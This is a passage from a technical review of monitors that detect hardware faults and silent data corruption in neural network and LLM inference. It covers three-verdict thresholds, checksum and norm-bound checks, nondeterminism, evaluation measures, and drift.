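The earlier losses were 1,000 for a missed fault, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for a check. With these losses, and with D = 100 and H = 5, the action with the lowest expected loss depends on the probability of a fault, p.

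| Probability of a fault | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| below 0.0011 | use the output without a check |
| 0.0011 to 0.05 | release it provisionally and check |
| 0.05 to 0.4 | hold it and check |
| above 0.4 | give a fault verdict |

The low-confidence band therefore splits into two parts. A faster check gives a wrong output less time to do harm. This lowers D, so provisional release is acceptable at higher values of p.

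### Delay, hardware and coverage

| Check | Effect on the main network | Extra hardware or memory | Faults covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures, comparing labels | pauses for 5 to 21 inferences without idle time or a second device | a few pictures and labels | persistent faults that change a test label |
| Test pictures, comparing softmax values | pauses for 10 inferences in every 10,000 | a few pictures and their softmax values | over 95% of single-bit flips in stored weights |
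| Four test patterns | pauses for four clock cycles per tile | 3% more array area | about 94% of permanent stuck-at faults in the array |
| Separate recomputing unit | no pause | a small computing unit and registers | persistent faults in array elements |
| Exits with an energy rule | no pause | extra classifiers | heavy damage to weights after the first exit |
| Exits with a weight check | a doubtful picture waits for the check and another pass | extra classifiers and under 1 KB per layer | heavy damage to weights, except in the first layer |
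| Second network with stored sums | answers continue, but each waits for a weight check | about 200% more memory | flips in stored weights, if only one copy of a layer is damaged |
| Two halves of an array | output waits until both agree | 15% more accelerator area | transient faults in the calculation |

Only duplicated calculation is designed to catch a transient fault in the arithmetic as it happens. A full re-run also exposes such a fault, so it complements stored test pictures, which detect persistent faults. A system could re-run the doubtful picture first. If the two labels agree but the score is still doubtful, it can run the test pictures in idle time. If these also pass, the more likely explanation is that the picture is difficult, and further hardware tests would add little.

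## Language models: rounding error, long outputs and selective replay

Most of the monitors described so far check a single label. A large language model generates its answer one token at a time, often hundreds of them, and each token depends on those before it. A full re-run therefore takes a lot of computation. Two answers are also hard to compare, because rounding alone can make two fault-free runs produce different texts.

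### How one wrong token spreads

A language model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and produces the first token of its answer. In the next stage, decoding, it repeatedly reads the latest token and produces the next one. It keeps intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid processing the earlier text again at every step.

A transient arithmetic fault can affect a language model's answer through to the end. If the fault changes a token, the model reads the wrong token at the next step, and the text that follows may differ from the fault-free output. If it changes an entry in the KV cache, every later step reads the corrupted entry, even when the current token was right.

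In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three language models on 13 tasks and found that prefill and first-token generation were the most vulnerable stages. They propose generating the first token twice and comparing the copies before decoding begins. The second copy reuses the cached prompt, so it adds little work, but a fault in the cache would affect both copies.

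### Why two healthy runs can differ

Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the result. Bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. The order of addition on a GPU depends partly on how many requests it processes together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits on a busy server.

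When two tokens have almost equal logits, a rounding difference can swap their ranking. This can change the output even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-ranked token, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an eight-billion-parameter model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged quickly after the first difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar differences when the type or number of GPUs changes, and almost none with 32-bit numbers.

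Many applications also choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A mismatch between two answers is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless both runs used the same random numbers and the same order of arithmetic.

### Replaying an operation, a token or a whole answer

| Replayed part | Extra work | What can remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| one operation | one matrix product | inputs that an earlier fault corrupted |
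| one token or a short window | one or more decoding steps | older entries in the KV cache |
| the whole answer | prefill and every decoding step | persistent faults |

Suppose a monitor gives a low-confidence verdict on token 400 of a 500-token answer. Replaying that token takes about a five-hundredth of the decoding work. But if the fault occurred at token 380 and corrupted the KV cache, the replay reads the same corrupted entry and probably returns the same token, so the system has to go back to a point before the fault.

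Gond and colleagues built a system that goes back in this way, although they designed it for rounding differences rather than faults. It generates tokens quickly in whatever batch is available, then replays a window of them in parallel with a fixed order of arithmetic. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next one from the replay and discards the rest. It also replaces the window's cache entries with those from the replay. Users receive tokens only after this check.

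Long windows take less time per token to verify, but the system must discard more text after a mismatch. It had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46.4% with 256-token windows. It therefore verifies short windows from several requests together. With 64 tokens from each of eight requests, it regenerated between 0% and 11% of tokens, depending on the workload.

The same loop should expose a transient fault that changes a token during decoding. It could not distinguish the fault from rounding, but the rollback repairs both. However, the design does not verify prefill, which Huang and colleagues found especially vulnerable.

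In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared answers from the same model in two 16-bit formats and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different texts. Their remedy applies the Top2Diff rule to each token and replays only the output layer, in 32 bits, when the two highest logits differ by less than 0.001. It triggered at 0.7% to 1.4% of steps, added less than 4% to the running time and raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU.

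The benefit disappeared with eight or more requests in a batch, because differences from earlier layers then dominated. Hardware faults would expose the same weakness, because recomputing only the output layer reuses the activations from earlier layers, including any errors a fault caused there.

In *RetryTrigger*, Jiao and Yu train a small model to decide when to duplicate an inference. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), its inputs are the highest token probability, the gaps between the leading tokens, the spread of the whole distribution and the time each step takes. Across seven language models, the method reduced silent data corruption by an average of 93% and added about 4% to the running time. The decision to duplicate can be read as a low-confidence verdict.

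### Checksums and the rounding allowance

Token probabilities give only indirect evidence about the arithmetic. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks each matrix product directly, without repeating it. Suppose a layer multiplies the activations (1, 2) by a weight matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (0, 4). The outputs are 3 and 9, which sum to 12. The check adds up each row of weights, which gives 4 and 4, and multiplies these sums by the activations, which gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. If a fault turns the 9 into 41, the outputs sum to 44, which does not match the check's total of 12.

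In a real model the two totals seldom match exactly, because the two calculations round differently. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds a rounding allowance. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) estimates this allowance from the mean, minimum and maximum of the values in each matrix. The method gave no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration.

The allowance is still much larger than the measured rounding difference. For BF16 products of 128 × 128 matrices, the difference was 0.84 and the allowance was 40.5, or 48 times as large. For 2048 × 2048 matrices, the allowance was 158 times as large. In one set of tests, the check found every flip in the top four exponent bits but at most 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit. The check was less sensitive with larger matrices, and for one kind of data its detection of flips in the third-lowest exponent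 bit fell from 73% to zero.

### Cauchy–Schwarz norm bounds

Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, replace the checksum with an upper limit on each output. Every output C_ij of a matrix product comes from multiplying a row a_i of activations by a column b_j of weights and adding up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

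|C_ij| ≤ ‖a_i‖ · ‖b_j‖

where ‖x‖, the norm of x, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. To save memory, the monitor uses a single limit for the whole product, the largest row norm times the largest column norm.

In the example, the activations (1, 2) have a norm of 2.24 and the larger column norm is 4.12, so the limit is 9.22. The corrupted value 41 exceeds it. If the fault had turned the 9 into a 5, the value would have stayed within the limit, but the checksum would have shown 8 instead of 12.

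The method makes no explicit allowance for rounding error. Rounding could in principle push a correct output over the limit, but only if the row and column were almost proportional. Most outputs should lie far enough below the limit that rounding does not push them over it. The team tested this rather than proving it, and found no false alarms in the fault-free runs.

They compared the method with V-ABFT on four dense models with seven to eight billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Mistral, Falcon3 and Llama 3. The prompts were 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 reading-comprehension questions. In each run they chose one layer and flipped the same bit in 1, 2, 64 or 256 outputs within a small block, during either prefill or decoding. They counted any change in the generated text as silent data corruption, even if the meaning stayed the same.

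On average, the norm bounds retained 99% of V-ABFT's detection capability. That figure is relative to V-ABFT, and both methods missed some of the faults that changed the text. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the results are so close because V-ABFT's allowances are also loose for these layers.

The norm bounds did much worse on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. They retained only 55% of V-ABFT's detection capability at the router, the small layer that chooses the sub-networks. A slight change in the router's outputs can change which sub-networks it chooses. The router also has only eight outputs, which probably tightens the checksum's allowance but leaves the norm limit unchanged.

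Checksum verification added about 6% to 13% to the running time, while the norm check added less than 5%, and almost nothing on the larger models. With 64 requests in a batch, the two added nearly equal amounts of time. These figures exclude the time spent calculating the thresholds, which the team measured separately. The norm check's thresholds took about a third as long to calculate as V-ABFT's, or 4% to 15% as long when the weight norms were stored in advance. Neither method covered the matrix products inside the attention calculation.

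### Deviations smaller than the allowance

A checksum comparison shows only the sum of the rounding error and any error from a fault. Suppose rounding normally contributes up to 1 in either direction and a fault contributes 0.3. The sum usually stays within the normal rounding range, so no threshold can separate faulty products from fault-free ones. A low-confidence verdict would not help either, because almost every fault-free product would fall into the same band, and the likelihood ratio there would be close to 1.

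A monitor could give a third, low-confidence verdict when a difference is larger than normal rounding error but within the allowance. For the 128 × 128 matrices, V-ABFT accepts a difference of 10 because it is below 40.5, even though it is about 12 times the measured rounding difference. A monitor could instead mark differences between, say, 3 and 40.5 as low-confidence and recompute only that product.

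The band could be fairly wide because each check is small. A model with 32 layers and seven checked products in each layer computes 224 checked products per token, or 112,000 for 500 tokens. If one sound product in 10,000 fell into the band, the system would repeat about 11 products over the whole answer. The replay must do the arithmetic in the same order, or rounding could again make the two results differ.

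An engineer can also reduce the allowance for rounding error. Many chips add up BF16 products in 32 bits and round only the final output. Gao and colleagues calculate that checking before this rounding makes the comparison about 1,000 times finer, but doing so requires changing the program that performs the multiplication.

For norm bounds, a band just below the limit would catch only unusually large values, so it would miss the change from 9 to 5, because 5 is an ordinary output. Small deviations are not always harmless. Altenbernd and colleagues found that even flips in the least significant digits sometimes changed the text. The KV cache was part of the cause, since fewer faults changed the answer when they disabled it and the model recalculated the earlier keys and values at every step.

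### Judging the text alone

A company that uses a model through an online service may see only the finished text. In *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED) for Large Language Models*, Zhu, Conde and colleagues (2024) look for faults in that text. They tested two models that are small by today's standards. T5, with 247 million parameters, summarised news articles, and OPUS-MT, with 78 million, translated Chinese into English.

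Their monitor calculates 16 features. Three measure how often words break normal spelling patterns, for example by repeating a letter three times in a row or having a capital in the middle. The other 13 describe the text as a whole, including word length and the shares of vowels, digits, nouns and verbs. A random forest, the kind of classifier that Reviriego and colleagues used for CLIP and BERT, then predicts whether the text is corrupted.

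The team flipped random bits in the stored weights until they had 100 faults per model that changed at least one output. At the default threshold, the monitor missed 11% of the corrupted summaries and flagged 2% of the sound ones. For translations, the figures were 9% and 1%. With other thresholds, it caught close to 90% of errors while repeating 1% of sound outputs, or about 95% while repeating around 20%.

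Computing the features and running the classifier took 11 milliseconds per text, compared with 453 for a summary and 113 for a translation. By the earlier formula, the average summary would need about 1.03 times the usual work at the 1% setting and 1.22 times at the 20% setting. Like the system of Reviriego and colleagues, this one always accepts the second run after an alarm, so it has the same weakness with persistent faults.

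These detection rates depend on how badly the injected faults damaged the text. Many of the faults produced strings of nonsense or endless repetition. The features cannot detect a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, and Zhu and colleagues give the example "I play melon", which would pass a check based on grammatical categories. The team also appears to have split the texts, rather than the faults, between training and testing. If so, the classifier had already been trained on other outputs of the same 100 faults, and it might detect fewer new faults.

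### Alarm sensitivity and replay in training

Two studies from 2026 measure the trade-off between sensitive alarms and needless replays in more detail. Both concern training, not inference. Each training step updates the weights, and a system can repeat a suspicious step before applying the update.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks on the forward pass, the part of a training step that resembles inference. The first recomputes the queries and keys, which determine how strongly tokens influence each other, and compares compact fingerprints of the bits in both results. This detects deviations of any size, without a rounding allowance. The second measures how much selected layers change the overall size of the activations, and compares each of six GPUs with the median of the rest.

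The team set the threshold for the second check by multiplying the largest deviations seen in normal training by a safety factor. The table shows the effect of this factor on two small language models.

| Safety factor | Llama: false alarms in 200 steps | Llama: faults caught, of 96 | Qwen: false alarms in 200 steps | Qwen: faults caught, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33 | 96 | 17 | 39 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 58 | 0 | 39 |
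| 2.0 | 1 | 58 | 0 | 39 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 39 |

The team chose 2.5, but a three-way monitor could treat scores between the thresholds for 1.0 and 2.5 as low-confidence. On Llama, this band would contain 38 of the 96 faults and 33 of the 200 clean steps, a likelihood ratio of only 2.4. On Qwen, it would contain 17 clean steps and no faults, so every replay it triggered would be unnecessary.

In complete training runs, the two checks together caught 71% of the injected forward faults on Llama and 63% on Qwen, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. They caught every fault injected directly into the queries and keys. Most of the missed faults were small. The checks caught 41% to 43% of faults that corrupted only ten values and 78% to 86% of those that corrupted 100,000. The complete method, which also protects the backward pass, added 1.65% to the time per step on Llama and 6.76% on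 Qwen.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) detect faults by watching for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates. A more sensitive setting found more faults but repeated more sound training steps, while a less sensitive one left the trained model slightly worse. At the chosen setting, fault-free training raised no false alarms, and detection added about 1% to the running time.

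Repeating the step both checks for a fault and repairs it. If the jump disappears, that suggests the first calculation was corrupted. In models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, replay brought the final error back to the fault-free level. Without it, each injected fault set progress back by about 30 to 40 steps.

Both teams switched off fault injection during the replay, so their recovery results apply only to faults that have ended before the replay. An inference system could use the duplicate calculation of queries and keys unchanged. Comparing GPUs would require running several copies of the model at once, and the size of weight updates cannot be checked during inference because the weights do not change.

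## Measuring a three-way monitor, and how its thresholds fail in use

A true-positive rate and a false-positive rate are enough to describe a monitor with two verdicts. A third verdict leaves some faulty inferences undecided, and the two rates don't show how many. A tester can count these as caught, count them as missed or leave them out, and each choice gives the same monitor a different score.

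### Two true states and three verdicts

The invented results below come from a test with 1,000 critical faults and 10,000 fault-free inferences.

| | Fault | Low-confidence | No-fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical fault | 590 | 400 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Fault-free | 20 | 2,000 | 7,980 | 10,000 |

Excluding the undecided cases, the monitor flagged 590 of 600 faults and 20 of 8,000 fault-free inferences, a true-positive rate of 98.3% and a false-positive rate of 0.25%. But it flagged only 590 of all 1,000 faults and sent a fifth of all fault-free inferences to a further check. The next table includes the undecided cases.

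| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critical faults passed as fine | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| False alarms | 20 / 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Critical faults left undecided | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Fault-free inferences left undecided | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% |
| Faults missed after a check that overlooks 10% | (10 + 40) / 1,000 | 5% |
| Faults missed after a check that overlooks 50% | (10 + 200) / 1,000 | 21% |

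If half of the undecided faults are persistent, a re-run on the same device could miss that half. The whole system would then miss 21% of critical faults, although the monitor itself labels only 1% of them as no-fault.

A monitor can improve its apparent accuracy by deciding fewer cases. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) compares a system that withholds only its wrong answers with one that also withholds some correct ones. Both are 100% accurate on the answers they give. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) therefore recommends measures that capture both accuracy and the share of cases decided.

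Selective risk, a common measure, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) explains that it suits someone who has one accepted answer and wants to know the chance that it is wrong. If one inference in 10,000 is faulty, the monitor in the example has a selective risk of about one in 800,000. A reader cannot tell from that figure that the monitor withheld a fifth of the outputs.

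### Counting undecided cases as errors

Medical researchers face the same problem with unclear test results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting these results separately and using intention to diagnose, a cautious rule that counts an unclear result as a missed disease if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applies the rule to inconclusive answers from ChatGPT.

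How inconclusive results are counted can change measured accuracy considerably. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, pooled studies of heart-artery scans. Including the unreadable scans lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.93 and the likelihood ratio of a positive result from 9.1 to 4.4. For needle tests of breast lumps, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* gives a likelihood ratio of 570 by the conventional method and 16 if every suspect result counts as an error.

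For the invented monitor, calculating a separate likelihood ratio for each verdict is more useful than calculating a single one. The ratios are 295 for fault, 2 for low-confidence and 0.0125 for no-fault, so a fault verdict is strong evidence of a fault, while a low-confidence verdict only doubles the odds. A single ratio would be 393 with the low-confidence cases left out and 2.9 with them counted as errors, and neither figure describes a system that checks those cases.

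### Measures for classifiers that may withhold an answer

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures for classifiers that can reject their own predictions. It studies ordinary mistakes rather than hardware faults. In one test, a random forest looked for attacks in network traffic, and the system withheld the forest's answer if either the input or the output failed a check. The table gives the results per 1,000 cases.

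| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer given | 752 | 25 | 777 |
| Answer withheld | 125 | 98 | 223 |
| Total | 877 | 123 | 1,000 |

The measures are:

- the error rate without withholding, 12.3%
- the remaining error rate, 2.5% of all cases
- the share of answers withheld, 22.3%
- the error drop, or share of mistakes withheld, 79%
- the share of withheld answers that were wrong, 43.9%

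The last two measures should be read together, because a system that withholds every answer also achieves an error drop of 100%. On data from a metro train, the same design removed almost all the mistakes, and 99% of the answers it withheld were wrong.

For a fault monitor, the share of withheld answers that are wrong depends heavily on how rare faults are. In the invented test, 400 of the 2,400 undecided inferences were faulty, or 17%. If only one inference in 10,000 were faulty, the share would fall to about one in 5,000, although the monitor would be no worse.

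None of these measures shows how much harm the remaining errors do. Missing a pedestrian may cause a death, while mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how the system behaves. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluations that run the same simulated drives with and without a monitor. The comparison shows how much danger the monitor prevents, how much remains and how often it intervenes unnecessarily.

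### How the test affects the score

Some studies count a missed fault as a success if it was harmless. *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues, 2021) tests a detector that measures the share of active neurons in each layer and raises an alarm when this share is unusual. The paper defines "coverage" as the share of injected cases in which the detector raised an alarm or the label stayed right. The table shows the results for AlexNet, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

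| Faults injected | Flagged | Label affected | Coverage | Coverage without a detector | Harmful cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.7% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 53% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 9.9% | 98.4% | 90.1% | 84% |
| 10 | 19.8% | 14.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% | 78% |

With one fault, the detector missed about half of the harmful cases, yet its coverage was above 99%. Even with no detector, coverage would have been 98.3%. (The 53% is imprecise because only about 17 of the 1,000 cases were harmful.)

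The detection rate also depends on whether it is calculated over wrong answers or over faults. The activation sums in *DOC* detected 98.5% of wrong answers but only 17% of the faults that can cause them. Turco and colleagues measured false alarms only on inferences with an injected fault, and the sums wrongly stopped 1.04% of these. They treat the false-alarm rate on fault-free inferences as negligible because the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean.

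Faults are usually easier to detect when there are more of them. In *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (2023), coverage generally rose with the fault rate and reached 100% for most models at rates of 0.05% and 0.1%. If these rates refer to weights, a rate of 0.05% in a network with ten million weights means 5,000 faults, so the result is weak evidence that the method would detect a single flipped bit.

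A check that works well in one number format can work poorly in another. A range check caught about 99% of label-changing faults in 32-bit networks but only 3% to 13% in the 8-bit networks of the *DeepDyve* study. Results also vary within one format. In the 32-bit tests by Geissler and colleagues, activation faults often caused errors through the sign bit and other exponent bits as well as the top exponent bit, unlike weight faults. Activation faults also produced more false alarms, because some pushed a value out of range without changing the label.

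Most of these studies inject faults in software, which gives limited access to the hardware. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) warns that the results may be unrealistic because the fault models are too simple. The best-ranked protection method can change if studies instead inject permanent faults into a chip's instructions.

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of faulty cases than a monitor would receive in use. As with the quantile markers, this raises precision, but it leaves the true-positive and false-positive rates unchanged apart from sampling error.

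### Which published figures are comparable

Comparisons are most reliable within one study, where every method faces the same faults on the same network.

| Figures | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit and energy on ResNet-20 | yes | same network, faults and false-positive rule |
| Top2Diff and highest probability as triggers for a re-run | yes | same networks and faults |
| Maximum logit (73% of critical faults at 10% false positives) and supervising network (92.3% at 3.8%) | no | different networks and number formats, and only the supervising network's false positives are fault-free inferences |
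| Maximum logit (73%) and activation sums in *DOC* (98.5%), both on ResNet-20 | no | the maximum-logit study set aside NaN and infinity, while *DOC* includes faults that cause them |

Bolchini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Suite for Resilience Assessment of Deep Learning Models*, found that implementations of ResNet-20 differed in their resilience to faults, even though all were trained on CIFAR-10 in the same software framework. To make comparisons fairer, the suite provides 16 trained networks with lists of injected faults and their effects. Monitors tested on these networks and faults would at least be compared on the same task.

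Agreeing on which faults are critical is harder when a network labels every pixel instead of the whole picture. Turco's *Enhancing AI Systems Safety and Reliability* describes 68,000 picture-fault pairs that people labelled by hand as critical or not. On these pairs, a monitor that checks the area, position, symmetry and shape of the labelled regions found 99.05% of the critical cases and flagged 1.83% of the others.

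### How scores drift after deployment

Thresholds depend on the scores the engineer collected before deployment. Suppose fault-free scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and faulty scores follow the same curve with a mean of 5. The monitor gives a low-confidence verdict for scores between 2.33 and 4 and a fault verdict for scores above 4. The table shows what happens if every score shifts by one standard deviation.

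| Shift | Fault-free, low-confidence | Fault-free, fault verdict | Faulty, no-fault verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| up by 1 | 9.0% | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| down by 1 | 0.04% | almost 0% | 4.7% |

An upward shift is easy to notice because the system runs nine times as many checks and raises about 40 times as many false alarms. A downward shift is more dangerous. Checks and false alarms almost disappear, so the monitor seems to have improved, but it misses about 12 times as many faults.

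New kinds of input are one cause of drift. Ferreira and colleagues list examples such as snow, a defective camera, pedestrians in winter clothes for a network trained on summer pictures, and a dog for a network that has no class for dogs. The direction of the shift depends on the score. Fog may narrow the margin between the top two classes and send many correct inferences into the low-confidence band, while another unfamiliar picture may get a high confidence and pass.

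A threshold chosen for one kind of data may also work badly on another. Khokhar and colleagues withheld every answer with a probability below 80%. For a logistic regression classifier, this rule withheld 62.1% of answers on network traffic, 5.6% on the metro data and 10.9% on a collection of software errors. It withheld none of a decision tree's answers, all of which had a probability of 100%.

Heat can change how often faults occur on a digital chip, though it should not change the logits of a correct inference. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, noticed that fault rates varied when their chip became hot and changed its clock speed, so they cooled it with a fan. Ageing can also make faults more common. If faults become ten times as common, the likelihood-ratio cutoff for each verdict falls to about a tenth of its previous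 value, so both score thresholds should move.

If a monitor measures physical quantities, heat and ageing can shift its scores. For example, the voltage sensors of Meyers and colleagues measure signal speed, which temperature and ageing also affect. Analog accelerators have a similar problem because the electrical quantities that represent their weights can drift.

### Faults in the monitor

The hardware running a monitor can also fail. An operator will soon notice a fault that causes constant alarms, but may miss one that stops the monitor from raising any. A single bit flip could turn a threshold of 4, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, into about 7 × 10^19, which no ordinary score would exceed.

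The detector of Köylü and colleagues raises an alarm when enough layers behave unusually. If a fault pushed this threshold above the number of layers in the network, the detector could never raise an alarm. They recommend keeping such settings in specially protected memory. Programming errors are another risk. Their pseudocode counts a warning when a layer is within its normal range, the opposite of what their text describes, so a detector that copied it exactly would flag normal behaviour.

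A random bit flip is much more likely to hit the network than the monitor's settings, because AlexNet has about 60 million weights and the monitor stores only a few numbers per layer. But a damaged setting can disable the monitor until someone restores the setting. An engineer can test for this by regularly giving the monitor stored scores that should produce each of the three verdicts. This test does not cover the circuits that compute the scores, so to test those the engineer would also have to inject a known fault into a spare copy of the network.

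### Deliberate faults

An attacker can cause faults by using software to change stored weights or by physically disturbing the chip. Kučerák and colleagues studied the second method by applying single electromagnetic pulses to a small commercial accelerator. They ran 1,536 trials at a sensitive spot on the chip, using three image classifiers.

Between 18% and 31% of the pulses, depending on the network and the timing, caused lasting silent corruption. Accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the team reloaded the model, while the device kept returning answers normally. Pulses also had this effect when the device was idle with a model loaded, so checking the model only at loading time is not enough. Another 12% to 40% of the pulses made the device fail visibly, for example by hanging.

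Kučerák and colleagues report these failures separately because an error rate based only on completed trials can mislead. For the network VGG-11, with pulses during inference, accuracy changed in 58% of completed trials. These made up 35% of all trials, and another 40% of all trials ended in device failure.

The team recorded the full outputs for 22 cases of lasting corruption. In 12, the logits reached the limits of the number format, and the network gave every picture the same label. A range check would catch these cases, but a monitor that flags only a low maximum logit would not. In the other ten, the logits stayed in their normal range, but only about 23% of the labels matched those of the reloaded model. If each test picture independently had the same 23% chance of a matching label, three test pictures would expose such a fault about 99% of the time.

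These results come from one device, and the team searched for a sensitive spot before measuring the rates. They do not predict how often natural faults occur. The team did not run an equally long campaign without pulses to rule out other causes.

Köylü and colleagues consider attackers who change weights in memory. Besides the activation detector, they tested one that runs a reference picture through the network and compares all the outputs with stored values. It raised no false alarms and caught nearly every fault that affected the label. However, each picture in the test appears to have served as its own reference, so any fault that changed its label would also change the outputs the detector compared. A detector with a fixed reference picture could miss faults that affect only other pictures.

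Running the reference picture after every inference doubles the computing time. Köylü and colleagues therefore suggest, but did not test, running it only after the activation detector raises an alarm, which it did on 1.6% of fault-free AlexNet inferences. One can read the alarm as a low-confidence verdict and the reference picture as the check. This would remove the false alarms, but the system would still miss any fault that the activation detector missed or that ended before the check.

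Both detectors were tested on randomly placed faults. An attacker who knows the monitor could choose changes that keep its score within the normal limits, so a detection rate for random faults does not apply to deliberate ones. An attacker could also use up the system's capacity for checks by causing many low-confidence verdicts.

### Recalibration

The engineer can correct drift by setting the thresholds again with recent data. Ferreira and colleagues note that true labels are often unavailable in use, so the system has to record its inputs for people to label later, and the engineer has to repeat the evaluation regularly. A hardware-fault monitor doesn't need these labels, because the engineer can run the recorded inputs on a trusted device and compare the outputs.

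Recalibrating the thresholds can hide a fault that is already present, as with the adaptive monitor of Lukina and colleagues, so the engineer should first test the hardware with stored pictures. New fault-free data don't show how the scores of faulty inferences have changed, so the engineer must also inject faults again. Monthly recalibration is too slow if the input changes within minutes, as when a car enters fog.

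### Separate detectors for inputs and hardware

A system can check separately for unfamiliar inputs and damaged hardware, as the decision tree of Geissler and colleagues partly does. If the input is unfamiliar but the hardware passes its tests, the system can treat the label as uncertain without replacing the device. If a familiar input gets an unusual score, a hardware test is more urgent.

The input detector should not rely on the network's own activations, because a hardware fault could make a familiar picture look unfamiliar. Khokhar and colleagues used a separate classifier to check inputs. It removed nearly all the random forest's mistakes on the metro data, but on pictures the input checks withheld few answers and caught few mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues add that many unfamiliar inputs are harmless, so an input alarm does not prove that the label is wrong, and that some familiar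 inputs lead to mistakes.

### Alarms on the undecided share

The system can also count its low-confidence verdicts without knowing which were right. If 5% of inferences are normally undecided, 1,000 inferences should produce about 50 such verdicts, with a standard deviation of about 7 if they are independent. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off if there were more than 70 low-confidence verdicts or fewer than 30. The lower limit matters because a downward drift makes the monitor miss more faults while the number of checks falls. Similar video frames would make the count vary more, so the limits should be based on recordings of real sequences.

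The input, the hardware or the monitor can each change the share of undecided verdicts, and the change alone doesn't show which one did. Some faults don't change the share. In *DOC*, the margin fell below the threshold in 5.5% of faulty inferences and 5.525% of fault-free ones, so an alarm on this share would have missed most of those faults.

Counting how often each label appears can help with such cases. In the electromagnetic study, when lasting corruption left the logits in their normal range, the most common label's share of pictures rose from 0.4% to about 8%. But a motorway camera may record almost only cars for an hour, so the system would need data on which labels are normal for the scene.
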